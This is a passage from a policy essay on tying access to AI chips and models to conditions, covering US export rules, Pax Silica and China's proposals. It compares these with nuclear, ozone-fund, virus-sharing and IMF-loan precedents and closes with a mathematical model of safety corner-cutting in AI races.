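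Most of the conditions apply to the sellers. The hardware in a package must normally have at least 51% American content by value, and the company behind the model must usually be at least 51% American-owned. No member, subcontractor or local partner may be based in or controlled by a "country of concern", a legal category for adversaries. Applicants must also describe their privacy and cybersecurity measures. No eligibility test covers whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

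A foreign company can take the leading role in hardware or models only in a package for its own country, and only if the Commerce Secretary decides that this serves the American national interest. This gives a government that wants to build up a domestic AI industry some room to do so, at US discretion.

The International Trade Administration also says the case for support is strongest in markets where American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and a rival's. A country therefore becomes a priority when a Chinese firm is bidding there, whether or not its people need the technology most, so governments have a good reason to invite Chinese bids.

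The licences that let Nvidia and Cerebras supply the United Arab Emirates required the country to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports similar terms for Saudi Arabia and estimates that they would double costs if Washington applied them elsewhere.

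That estimate is probably too high, because an investor in an American data centre owns something that may earn a return. But the buyer still has to raise twice as much capital. A sovereign wealth fund can do that and a heavily indebted government can't, so terms that Abu Dhabi can accept would shut out much of the developing world.

In early 2026 the Commerce Department considered applying this approach generally. Under its draft, orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have received quick approval. Larger buyers would have had to disclose their business activities and admit American inspectors. Anyone building a cluster of 200,000 or more chips would also have had to invest in the United States, and their government would have had to give security assurances. The department dropped the draft within weeks. The halt proposed by Scher and colleagues would need similar inspections,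 although the department wanted to use its inspections to enforce export conditions.

Even China could buy some chips if the sale met the conditions in a US rule published in January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Exporters had to certify that American customers had enough supply and that production for China wouldn't take up factory capacity needed for those customers. The Chinese buyer had to show that its security procedures were good enough, and an independent tester in the United States had to check the chip's performance.

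### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led coalition launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. Fifteen countries had signed its declaration by June 2026, according to *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), an article in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune by Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser. Its backers call it a "coalition of capabilities". For example, Australia has critical minerals, Japan makes specialty chemicals, and the Gulf states have energy and capital.

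Christopher Cytera doubts that members were chosen for their capability. Writing for CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy, he notes that Germany was absent and that Taiwan and the Netherlands, which control the most important steps in making advanced chips, were only guests. Singapore and Israel were members without controlling any of those steps. He concludes that Washington cared more about whether a country's foreign policy matched that of the United States.

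Taiwan is weak evidence for this because its disputed status complicates any declaration between governments, and it later endorsed the principles through a separate arrangement. The absence of Germany, France and Italy is stronger support for Cytera. Under either explanation, a country that needs access but has nothing to offer in return has no obvious way to join.

The coalition's demands are vague, but Washington wants partners to coordinate export controls and screen foreign investment. Pablo Chavez, an analyst quoted by Cytera, contrasts this with the American decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a 25% fee: "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." The fee doesn't reduce any danger the chips pose in China, and if they are safe enough to sell there, it is hard to see why allies should give up comparable sales. A defender could reply that the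 H200 is an older chip and that the restrictions should cover newer ones, but then the same rule should apply to everyone.

In return, members take part in joint projects, such as a semiconductor facility planned in Israel on a 99-year lease. Fedasiuk thinks that shared projects will also keep the peace, and points out that Israel and Qatar joined within 48 hours of each other. Countries that build on American chips, cloud services and models will find it costly to switch for decades, which he considers an advantage. This dependence is a risk for a partner government that has to renegotiate its contract in ten years. Fedasiuk also warns that Washington will provoke a backlash if it treats its partners as vassals.

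### New controls in November 2026

On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department formally repealed the Diffusion rule and replaced it with narrower controls. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or other restricted countries. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

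This condition still applies after the sale. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre with chips already installed needs American permission if it later starts renting that much power to Chinese companies. Exporters must also obtain evidence of how a data centre checks who owns its customers.

Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because American officials see a higher risk of diversion there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The exemption may be reasonable, since the US government can punish an American firm more easily than a Malaysian one, but it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, which go beyond withholding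 chips.

Exports to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, unless everyone involved has prior approval. Singapore and the Emirates had both signed the Pax Silica declaration, but membership didn't exempt them from new controls. In the earlier incentive model, such changes lower p, the chance that the giver keeps its promise.

The new rule also removed the control on model weights. The US government can still restrict a particular model, as it showed with its June 2026 order to Anthropic. The Diffusion rule would have left ordinary online use of such models open, and would have let companies from the eighteen favoured allies hold the weights if they met security standards. The June order covered all foreign nationals, including citizens of allies. It was more an exclusion than a condition, because customers can't earn access by changing nationality. The access for "trusted partners"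 that the G7 governments discussed that month would at least give other countries a standard to meet, if that standard were written down.

### China's open invitation

China presents its own approach as the opposite of this. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report by Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, lists the government's main plans, including a Global AI Governance Initiative, an AI Safety Governance Framework and a Global AI Governance Action Plan. China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which its foreign minister later invited every country to join.

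Zeng and colleagues describe the plans as balancing development with safety and including guidelines against losing control of AI. The plans therefore address that risk more explicitly than the recent American export terms do. But the guidelines are not conditions of access. Zeng and colleagues mention no requirement that a country must meet before it receives Chinese technology, so on paper China's offer is close to unconditional.

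The report favours a system centred on the United Nations and criticises countries that seek strategic advantage through export controls and "technological blockades". Many of its contributors work for Chinese companies and institutes, so it is better evidence of how China wants other countries to see its policy than of what Chinese suppliers put in their contracts. A government could join the new organisation freely and still become dependent on a Chinese cloud company. China would also gain influence by founding a body that many countries joined, even if it asked them for nothing at the start.

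### What the conditions are for

The table sorts the main American conditions by purpose. "Security" means protection against theft or diversion, and "safety" means a direct attempt to limit catastrophic uses of AI.

| Policy | Condition | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule (never enforced) | Most countries stay under a cap on chips | Safety |
| Diffusion rule | Exporters need a licence for the most powerful closed weights | Safety |
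| Diffusion rule | Companies that want more chips pass a security review | Security |
| Diffusion rule | Governments that want a higher cap promise to protect the chips | Security |
| Diffusion rule | Favoured countries' firms are likely to serve shared foreign policy interests | Political alignment |
| AI Exports Program | Hardware has at least 51% American content | Commercial advantage |
| AI Exports Program | No companies from countries of concern take part | Political alignment |
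| AI Exports Program | Packages meet cybersecurity standards | Security |
| Gulf licences | Buyers match their own AI spending with investment in the United States | Commercial advantage |
| Chip sales to China | American customers have enough supply | Commercial advantage |
| Chip sales to China | The seller pays a 25% fee | Commercial advantage |
| Chip sales to China | The buyer has adequate security | Security |
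| Pax Silica | Members coordinate export controls and investment screening | Political alignment |
| November 2026 rule | Chips for six named countries need a licence | Security |
| November 2026 rule | Data centres check who owns their customers | Security |

Only two of the fifteen conditions directly concern catastrophic risk, and both were part of a rule that the US government never enforced and has since repealed. Of the rest, six concern security, four commercial advantage and three political alignment. Some of these labels are debatable. For instance, the cap on chips also protected the American lead, and a ban on Chinese partners may both prevent spying and reward loyalty.

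A broader count would include the security conditions, bringing the total to eight, because a stolen model or a diverted cluster could contribute to a disaster. These conditions do address a hazard, but American officials are mostly concerned that China or another adversary will use the technology. A reckless project run by an approved company in a friendly country could meet all the security conditions.

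None of the fifteen policies requires a recipient to test its models for dangerous abilities, regulate its developers or join a safety agreement, the main things O'Keefe and Belfield want in exchange for chips. The worry that conditional sharing becomes leverage is therefore well founded, though the United States has used its leverage more to advance its security and business interests than to win votes or treaties. These policies are poor evidence about whether a deal with safety conditions would work, because nobody has yet offered one.

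### Does strategic sharing concentrate power?

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that sharing AI's benefits for strategic reasons will reinforce the concentration of power in the United States and China. Governments treat AI as a matter of national security and restrict its spread. Private developers see little profit in the "Global Majority", the non-rich countries where most of the world's people live, and those countries often lack the skills and infrastructure to use what they receive. When a leading state does share, it therefore chooses recipients and terms that help it compete with its rival.

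Wiaterek and Snoeij compare sharing AI to foreign aid, which states also use to win influence. They think AI could affect the world order more, because middle powers supply a smaller part of AI resources than of aid, so a poor country has fewer donors to turn to. Advocates who present sharing as a way to strengthen American leadership may get results sooner, but Wiaterek and Snoeij fear that recipients will end up with little autonomy.

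These countries say they want control over AI for their own development and sovereignty as AI economies. The UN General Assembly has passed a resolution on international cooperation to build AI capacity and created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can press such claims. The Secretary-General has also reported on ways to fund capacity-building, but these are voluntary, so a rich state can decline to contribute without breaking any obligation.

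The best answer to Wiaterek and Snoeij is that leading states might share almost nothing if sharing didn't serve their own interests. Sam Manning, who worked on the report by Dennis and colleagues, explains why in the podcast *Sam Manning on Benefits Sharing in the Context of AI* (Frazier, Manning and Patja, 2024). Countries with a technological lead want to keep it, so they have strong incentives to resist any plan to hand out chips or models. He therefore looks for forms of sharing that also benefit the companies and countries that already have the technology.

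Recent American policy gives this answer some support. The United States dropped its tiers partly because they offended dozens of countries, and it now helps exporters most readily where China is competing. Rivalry with China made it more willing to supply other countries, and an appeal to justice might not have.

But states have directed that supply, out of self-interest, towards countries that can pay or that matter to the rivalry. The Gulf states could match American investment dollar for dollar. A poor country with no minerals and no Chinese bidder has little to attract either side, though its need gives it the strongest claim. Self-interest can explain some sharing, but that does not mean the benefits reach the people who are owed them.

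Whether strategic sharing concentrates power also depends on what the recipient would have had without it. A country that runs its hospitals on an American system depends on the United States, but it may still be richer and better able to train engineers than if it had received nothing. If it uses those gains to build local skills before its contracts become hard to leave, sharing could increase its independence. The dependence will probably last if the contract forbids competing products or makes the country's data difficult to move.

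Wiaterek and Snoeij want the Global Majority to bargain for better terms, and suggest India as a possible champion. When they wrote, India was OpenAI's second-largest market and was preparing to host the next international AI summit. It could ask for frontier models and the means to develop them at home, and a company would be reluctant to lose so many customers. Most countries have smaller markets, so they would have to negotiate through regional alliances or persuade India to bargain for their access as well as its own.

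## What happened when earlier treaties tied technology or money to compliance?

No government has traded AI access for safety rules, so the best evidence on such deals comes from older ones. States have exchanged nuclear technology for promises not to build bombs, money for phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, virus samples for vaccines, and loans for economic reform. The ozone deal worked very well, and the countries that received the money complained little. The other deals have mixed or poor records.

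### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, has two classes of member. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China all exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967, and the treaty lets them keep their arsenals. Every other member promises in Article II not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in Article III to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that it isn't diverting nuclear material to make them. Article III also bars members from exporting nuclear material or specialised equipment to these non-nuclear members unless the agency can monitor it.

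In return, Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to exchange equipment and knowledge, with particular regard for developing countries. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

Some of these promises are more precise than others. An inspector can check whether a country has diverted plutonium, but Article IV names no amount of help and Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament. More than fifty years later, the treaty's five nuclear powers all still have nuclear weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Russia halted inspections under New START, its last arms treaty with the United States, in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year.

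India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1998 the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". Many member states have a similar grievance. In 2017, 122 governments voted to adopt a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everybody, and none of the nuclear powers has signed it.

Still, nearly every state belongs to the NPT, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. It is hard to say how much the promise of civilian technology contributed to this, because many governments never wanted a bomb, and others, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection. Wasil and colleagues list benefit sharing among the ways that security agreements attract members. Their case studies cover each agreement's purpose, powers, governance and violations, but don't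 measure whether the benefits changed any state's decision.

### Did nuclear help encourage restraint?

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme gives countries training, equipment and expert advice. Some projects support cancer treatment or crop research, while others concern the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling spent reactor fuel. The programme is open to IAEA members, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed the NPT. A state could therefore refuse the treaty and still receive some of the help offered for joining it.

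Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, examined whether this help affects decisions to seek nuclear weapons. They sorted the agency's projects from 1972 onwards by type and compared them statistically with the countries that started weapons programmes. States that received help with the fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. This is a problem for the nuclear bargain, because the agency was rewarding states for giving up nuclear weapons by teaching them skills that could help them build such weapons.

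Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk.

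A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for reactors and training first, in which case the help would be a result of its ambitions. Fuhrmann supplemented his statistics with case studies, but *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010), published in the same journal, challenged his article. In his own research, Kroenig blames a much narrower category, sensitive assistance, such as help with enriching uranium or extracting plutonium.

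By contrast, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) found that states with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely than others to pursue weapons or, if they did pursue them, to succeed. Miller accepts that reactors make it technically easier to build a bomb, but argues that they also create political obstacles. Foreign purchases, visible reactors and inspections give intelligence agencies more to watch. A country that depends on foreign suppliers for its electricity also has more to lose from sanctions.

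In the mid-1970s, South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium. It cancelled the purchase after the United States threatened to block finance for a Korean power reactor and to reconsider the two countries' security ties. The threat to its power programme probably contributed to the decision, though losing American military protection would have been far worse.

Fuhrmann and Miller can both be partly right, because they measured different things. A country can sign a cooperation agreement and train dozens of physicists without building a power station. It may then gain skills without becoming dependent on a supplier. Hymans (2011) goes further than Miller and argues that civilian cooperation often hampers weapons work in developing countries. One plausible reason is that scientists with foreign training and contacts can find better jobs elsewhere.

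The evidence therefore suggests that help with the fuel cycle is a much riskier reward than help with radiotherapy. It doesn't support a general rule that sharing nuclear technology backfires.

### Changing the terms, and an exception for India

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common conditions for nuclear exports. From 1992 the group required most customers to put all their nuclear facilities under inspection, including those they had built themselves.

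The United States later asked some customers to give up making nuclear fuel, a demand known as the "Gold Standard". *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) discusses this demand and proposals to guarantee fuel supplies to countries that don't make their own. The United Arab Emirates accepted the Gold Standard in 2009. Its agreement lets it ask for new terms if the United States gives a neighbour a better deal.

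These are hazard-related conditions, since a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. But many developing countries saw them as a retreat from Article IV. They had already given up weapons in return for a right to peaceful technology, and the suppliers were now adding further conditions.

In 2008, at American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its inspection requirement. India put its civilian reactors under inspection and reaffirmed its moratorium on nuclear tests, but it kept its weapons and its military reactors and stayed outside the NPT. In the deal's favour, inspectors would see more of India's programme than before. But India had obtained much of what Article IV offers without giving up the bomb, and states that had given it up received no more than India did. Pakistan wanted similar treatment but didn't get it.

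The difference between India and Pakistan arose in good part because the United States wanted India as a counterweight to China. More generally, suppliers mostly used civilian nuclear aid to strengthen relations with allies, fellow democracies and the enemies of their enemies, according to Fuhrmann. His *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* found very little support for the idea that concern about proliferation determined who received aid. If suppliers don't choose recipients for their compliance, a state has less reason to comply in the hope of being chosen.

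Iran's experience shows the opposite problem, in which the recipient complies and the giver withdraws. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and the UN Security Council later imposed sanctions. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its programme and admitted more inspectors in return for relief from those sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran kept complying at first, as IAEA inspectors confirmed, but gradually stopped as the sanctions tightened. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

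The American government thought the agreement too weak, and a state may have good reasons to abandon a bad deal. But any country that the United States now asks to limit its AI programme can see that a new president might end the reward for doing so.

### Paying to protect the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used widely in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. They damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its members to cut, and later to end, their production and consumption of CFCs.

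Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year got ten extra years to make the cuts. India and China still did not join the treaty, arguing that rich countries had caused nearly all the damage and were now asking poorer ones to pay for more expensive refrigerators. In 1990 the members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund, financed by developed countries, and China and India joined the treaty over the next two years.

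The fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra cost of doing without the banned chemicals. If a refrigerator factory has to replace its machinery to use a different coolant, the fund pays only for the conversion and checks that the owner has destroyed the old equipment. By the 2020s, it had approved more than $4 billion for such work.

Members also restricted trade with countries outside the protocol, first in the chemicals and then in products that contained them. A country that stayed out would have found it harder to buy CFCs or to export refrigerators made with them. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that this threat was central to the treaty's success. Members rarely had to carry it out, because so many countries joined.

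In the earlier incentive model, a state joins if p × b − c ≥ u. With c = 4, p = 0.7 and u = 2, the benefit must be worth about 8.6. If a reliable fund pays the whole cost of complying, c falls to zero and a benefit of about 2.9 is enough. Trade restrictions also lower u, which reduces the benefit needed further. Because the fund pays for one project at a time, a government can't easily take the money and then leave, as O'Keefe worried states might do with chips.

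Every country in the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and together they have phased out about 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals. The ozone layer is slowly recovering. There has been some cheating. In 2018 scientists measuring the air reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since 2012, and other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

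This deal was probably a throffer as Steiner and Stevens define the term, since it combined a payment with a penalty for refusing. Yet the recipients complained about it far less than NPT members have about theirs. The simplest reason is that they gave up little by complying. They could also see the payment as compensation from the countries that had caused the damage, which is easier to accept than a favour. Rich countries also made the same cuts before the recipients did.

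Recipients also have power over the money. Developing countries hold seven of the 14 seats on the fund's executive committee, and if members can't reach consensus, a decision needs a majority of both the developing and the rich countries. The condition also binds the givers, because the protocol states that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on rich countries providing finance and technology. A country that doesn't receive enough help can notify the other members, who cannot start proceedings against it until they have considered its case.

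Even the trade restrictions had a fair exception. A non-member that met the same limits as members could ask to be exempted, so the restrictions penalized making or using the chemicals, and a country could avoid them without signing the treaty.

Indian and South Korean companies still complained that foreign chemical firms charged too much to license the substitutes, or refused to license them at all. The fund could pay for technology but had no power to make private owners sell it.

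### Virus samples in exchange for vaccines

In the nuclear and ozone deals, rich countries had most of the technology and money. But in early 2007, Indonesia withheld something rich countries needed when it stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the World Health Organization (WHO). Laboratories around the world had shared flu samples through a WHO network since 1952. Companies used the samples to make vaccines that many of the countries supplying the samples couldn't afford.

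Indonesia had suffered more human deaths from H5N1 than any other country. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without the government's permission. She demanded guaranteed access to vaccines before Indonesia would share more virus samples, citing the principle that states have sovereignty over their biological resources.

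This was a bargaining condition, because withholding virus samples made nobody safer. It could have delayed the discovery of a dangerous mutation and endangered people in every country, including Indonesia. Supari's critics argued this forcefully, and the same objection applies to a powerful state that withholds medical AI to win a treaty signature. Her defence is that the old system already left Indonesians unprotected. If a pandemic had begun, Indonesia would have supplied the virus and then waited behind richer countries for the vaccine.

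The refusal worked, though slowly. In 2011 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Vaccine and antiviral manufacturers that want samples from the network sign a contract with WHO and choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10% of their vaccine production during a pandemic or reserving at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also pay a total of about $28 million a year towards preparing for pandemics.

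The framework covers only flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, so it did nothing for poorer countries when Covid-19 arrived. Rich countries bought most of the early vaccines. South Africa got little in return when its scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and dozens of governments banned flights from southern Africa.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 was supposed to extend the exchange to other diseases. According to The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, its text calls for participating manufacturers to make 20% of their real-time production of relevant health products available to WHO during a pandemic. They would donate at least 10% of their production and sell WHO the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. Developing countries had pressed hard for a fixed share (Governing Pandemics Snapshot, 2025).

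But negotiators left the detailed rules to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, which they still hadn't finished in late 2026. The agreement can't take effect without it. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two competing designs. African countries want countries that find a pathogen to keep control of the samples and raw data, and to release them through a network of national and regional institutions. The European Union would connect existing laboratories and databases, with more flexible rules on access.

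The main dispute is over when a company becomes bound to share. In December 2025 more than 80 states, mostly developing ones, submitted draft contracts that would apply as soon as a company gets access. The EU accepts some form of binding contract but objects to imposing full obligations on everybody from the earliest stage of research. It argues that this would slow research, burden small companies and drive scientists to get their data elsewhere. These concerns are reasonable, since most early research never produces a vaccine. But if a company signs only once it has a product, the countries that supplied the virus will already have given up their leverage.

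Developing countries also object to anonymous access to genetic sequences. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* explains that users of a sequence cannot be required to share a vaccine if nobody knows who they are. Anonymous access matters more now than in 2007 because companies can design some vaccines from a published sequence without handling the virus.

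*Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that at talks in September 2026, Pakistan's delegate rejected voluntary contributions and goodwill as a substitute for binding contracts. The EU's chief negotiator had complained of a "transactional approach", and Indonesia replied for a group of developing countries: "There is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to." These governments don't object to conditions as such, but they want them to bind companies in rich countries as firmly as the duty to share binds the countries where outbreaks begin.

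Even basic definitions remained open. Delegates were still discussing whether to exclude influenza because of the existing framework, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, they announced significant progress and planned three further rounds for early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Negotiators had already missed a deadline in May 2026, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target.

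### Loans in exchange for economic reform

From 1980 the World Bank made "structural adjustment" loans to governments that promised to change their economic policies, for instance by cutting tariffs, selling state companies or reducing subsidies. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) attached similar conditions to its loans. A government usually received the money in instalments, so the lender could stop paying if the reforms stalled.

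In *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, David Dollar and Jakob Svensson (2000) examined 220 World Bank reform programmes. The Bank's own evaluators had judged that around a third of these failed to meet their objectives. Dollar and Svensson compared how well two sets of factors might explain the results. The first was the country's politics, including whether the government was elected and how stable the country was. The second was what the Bank could control, such as the number of conditions and the staff time spent preparing and supervising the loan.

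The second comparison could mislead, because the Bank may send more staff to a programme already in trouble, which would make supervision look harmful. After correcting for this, Dollar and Svensson found no relationship between success and anything under the Bank's control. A few facts about domestic politics correctly predicted the result about three-quarters of the time. In 2003, IMF researchers Anna Ivanova, Wolfgang Mayer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the IMF's programmes.

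The economist Paul Collier wrote in 1997 that Kenya's government had sold the same agricultural reform to the World Bank four times in fifteen years, and reversed it after each payment. The Bank kept lending because its staff were under pressure to make loans and because cutting off a poor country looked harsh. Randall Stone found in a 2004 study of IMF lending in Africa that the Fund punished broken promises less reliably when the borrower had close ties to the United States, France or Britain.

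Dollar and Svensson studied only governments that had accepted loans, so their results can't show how many would have attempted reform without the money. The results also can't show whether people became better off, because a programme could meet the Bank's objectives and still leave them poorer. But the main finding is plausible, because a reform such as ending a food subsidy needs ministers who will defend it for years, and a loan can't give a government such ministers.

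Borrowers often thought the conditions illegitimate as well as ineffective. In 1980 Julius Nyerere, the president of Tanzania, asked when the IMF had become an international ministry of finance. Some programmes encouraged governments to charge fees for clinics and primary schools, so people in great need had to pay. The World Bank and the IMF later encouraged borrowers to write their own reform plans, partly because so many imposed plans had failed.

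### What the ozone deal got right, and how far AI differs

The Multilateral Fund paid directly for its goal, replacing particular machines and chemicals. The nuclear bargain offered a separate reward, civilian nuclear technology, which sometimes made weapons easier to build. Development lenders paid governments to adopt policies that ministers often opposed, and the money didn't end their opposition.

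The ozone treaty's members also applied the rules fairly consistently, whereas nuclear suppliers and the IMF made exceptions for countries they valued. Consistency probably affected recipients' trust in the deal more than the size of the rewards did. A government that sees a friend of the United States excused from a condition will reasonably conclude that it would gain more from being a friend than from complying.

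Still, protecting the ozone layer was an unusually easy problem. Chemical companies could make substitutes for CFCs, and some of the largest expected to profit from selling them. A country that stops training frontier AI has no comparable substitute, and nobody can calculate its losses the way an engineer can price a new refrigerator production line. A secret training run also leaves no trace comparable to that of CFCs, which show up in air samples taken thousands of miles away. A fund like Montreal's would be better suited to covering narrower costs, such as securing a data centre or hiring staff to test models.

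The nuclear comparison is closest for chips, which are physical, scarce and hard to make. Sharing only the harmless uses is harder with AI than with nuclear technology. Reactor fuel and cancer treatment machines are separate products, while a single general-purpose AI model may help both diagnose disease and design a pathogen. Model weights, unlike uranium, can also be copied. Conditions on chips are easier to enforce than conditions on reactors because chips go out of date faster.

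Most poor countries will find it difficult to repeat Indonesia's success. A new virus can appear anywhere, so the world needs cooperation even from countries with little money or military power. Leading AI companies rarely depend on any one poor country, and they have already copied much of the public data they want. The contract would be easier to adapt to AI. A company could promise poorer countries a fixed share of its computing power before it received something it needed from them, such as access to health records.

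Development lending is in some ways too pessimistic a comparison for countries with no frontier AI project. Economic reform requires thousands of officials to change their daily work, whereas these countries would have to change little to comply with a cap on large training runs. The comparison is probably too optimistic for a government trying to build superintelligence, which would believe it was giving up far more than the political support Kenya's leaders stood to lose from agricultural reform.

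## Does sharing without conditions make AI development any safer?

The ozone fund and the nuclear bargain both attached conditions to their benefits. In a race between states, an unconditional promise can still change behaviour, because it changes how much a state loses by coming second. The simple model of joining and complying left out this effect because it described one state considering one deal. A benefit that the state would receive whatever it did cancelled out of that decision, so it seemed unable to improve safety.

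Suppose two countries are competing to build a very powerful AI system, and the one behind can catch up by skipping safety tests. If the winner will keep all the gains, the country behind has little to lose by skipping them. If the leader has promised to share its gains with everyone, the country behind will receive a share if the leader wins and nothing goes wrong, and each test it skips makes that less likely. This gives it a reason to run the tests even if nobody checks whether it does.

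Dennis and colleagues describe this as lowering the perceived cost of losing. It works only for promises about the future. A country that is behind already has cheap access to today's models however it behaves, so that access doesn't affect its choice about whether to race. Such promises also work only on countries that are racing, and most of the countries with the strongest claims of need are not.

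### Enmity and the temptation to cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this kind of race, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

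The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, a team can overtake almost any other team by dropping its precautions.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the others. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A promise that gives losers a share x of the value of winning therefore sets e at 1 − x. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims, but they don't discuss promises of money.

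The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each extra win is worth s × e to it, the difference between winning (s) and watching an equally careful rival win (s × (1 − e)). But the team was already going to win with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, so that se/µ = 1/n, which gives

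s = µ / (en).

If µ is at least as large as en, every team takes full precautions.

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, the formula gives s = 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. A promise that leaves losers with half the value of winning cuts e to 0.5, which removes the risk. If µ is 2, teams take full precautions even when e = 1, so sharing adds nothing to safety, because a promise helps only when teams would otherwise gain from taking shortcuts.

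Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. These are the risks of disaster that their formulas give for two teams and µ = 1:

| Loser's share of the value of winning | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 50% | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 75% | 0% | 47% | 23% |

A larger share always helps, but it helps much less once teams know how strong they are. The first column described AI reasonably well in 2013, because developers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Developers now publish test scores within days of releasing a model, so the other columns are probably more accurate today.

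The table also shows that information about capabilities makes this race more dangerous. This is a problem for conditional deals, because inspectors who check a state's compliance may reveal how far its project has got. An unconditional promise needs no inspectors. I would not put too much weight on this, though, since inspectors could report on a state's precautions without revealing its progress.

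### How large a share would be enough?

In a hypothetical example, a laggard that takes proper precautions has a 40% chance of winning the race, and its system has a 95% chance of being safe. Cutting corners raises its chance of winning to 60% but lowers its system's chance of being safe to 75%. The leader's system has a 95% chance of being safe in either case. The laggard values a safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. If the leader wins safely, the laggard gets the promised share, x.

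A careful laggard has a 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 chance of winning safely and a 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 chance of seeing the leader do so. For a reckless laggard, the figures are 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 and 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. It therefore stays careful if

0.38 + 0.57x ≥ 0.45 + 0.38x,

which requires x to be at least 0.07/0.19, or about 37%. Without the promise the laggard cuts corners, and the overall chance of disaster is 17%. With it, the chance is 5%.

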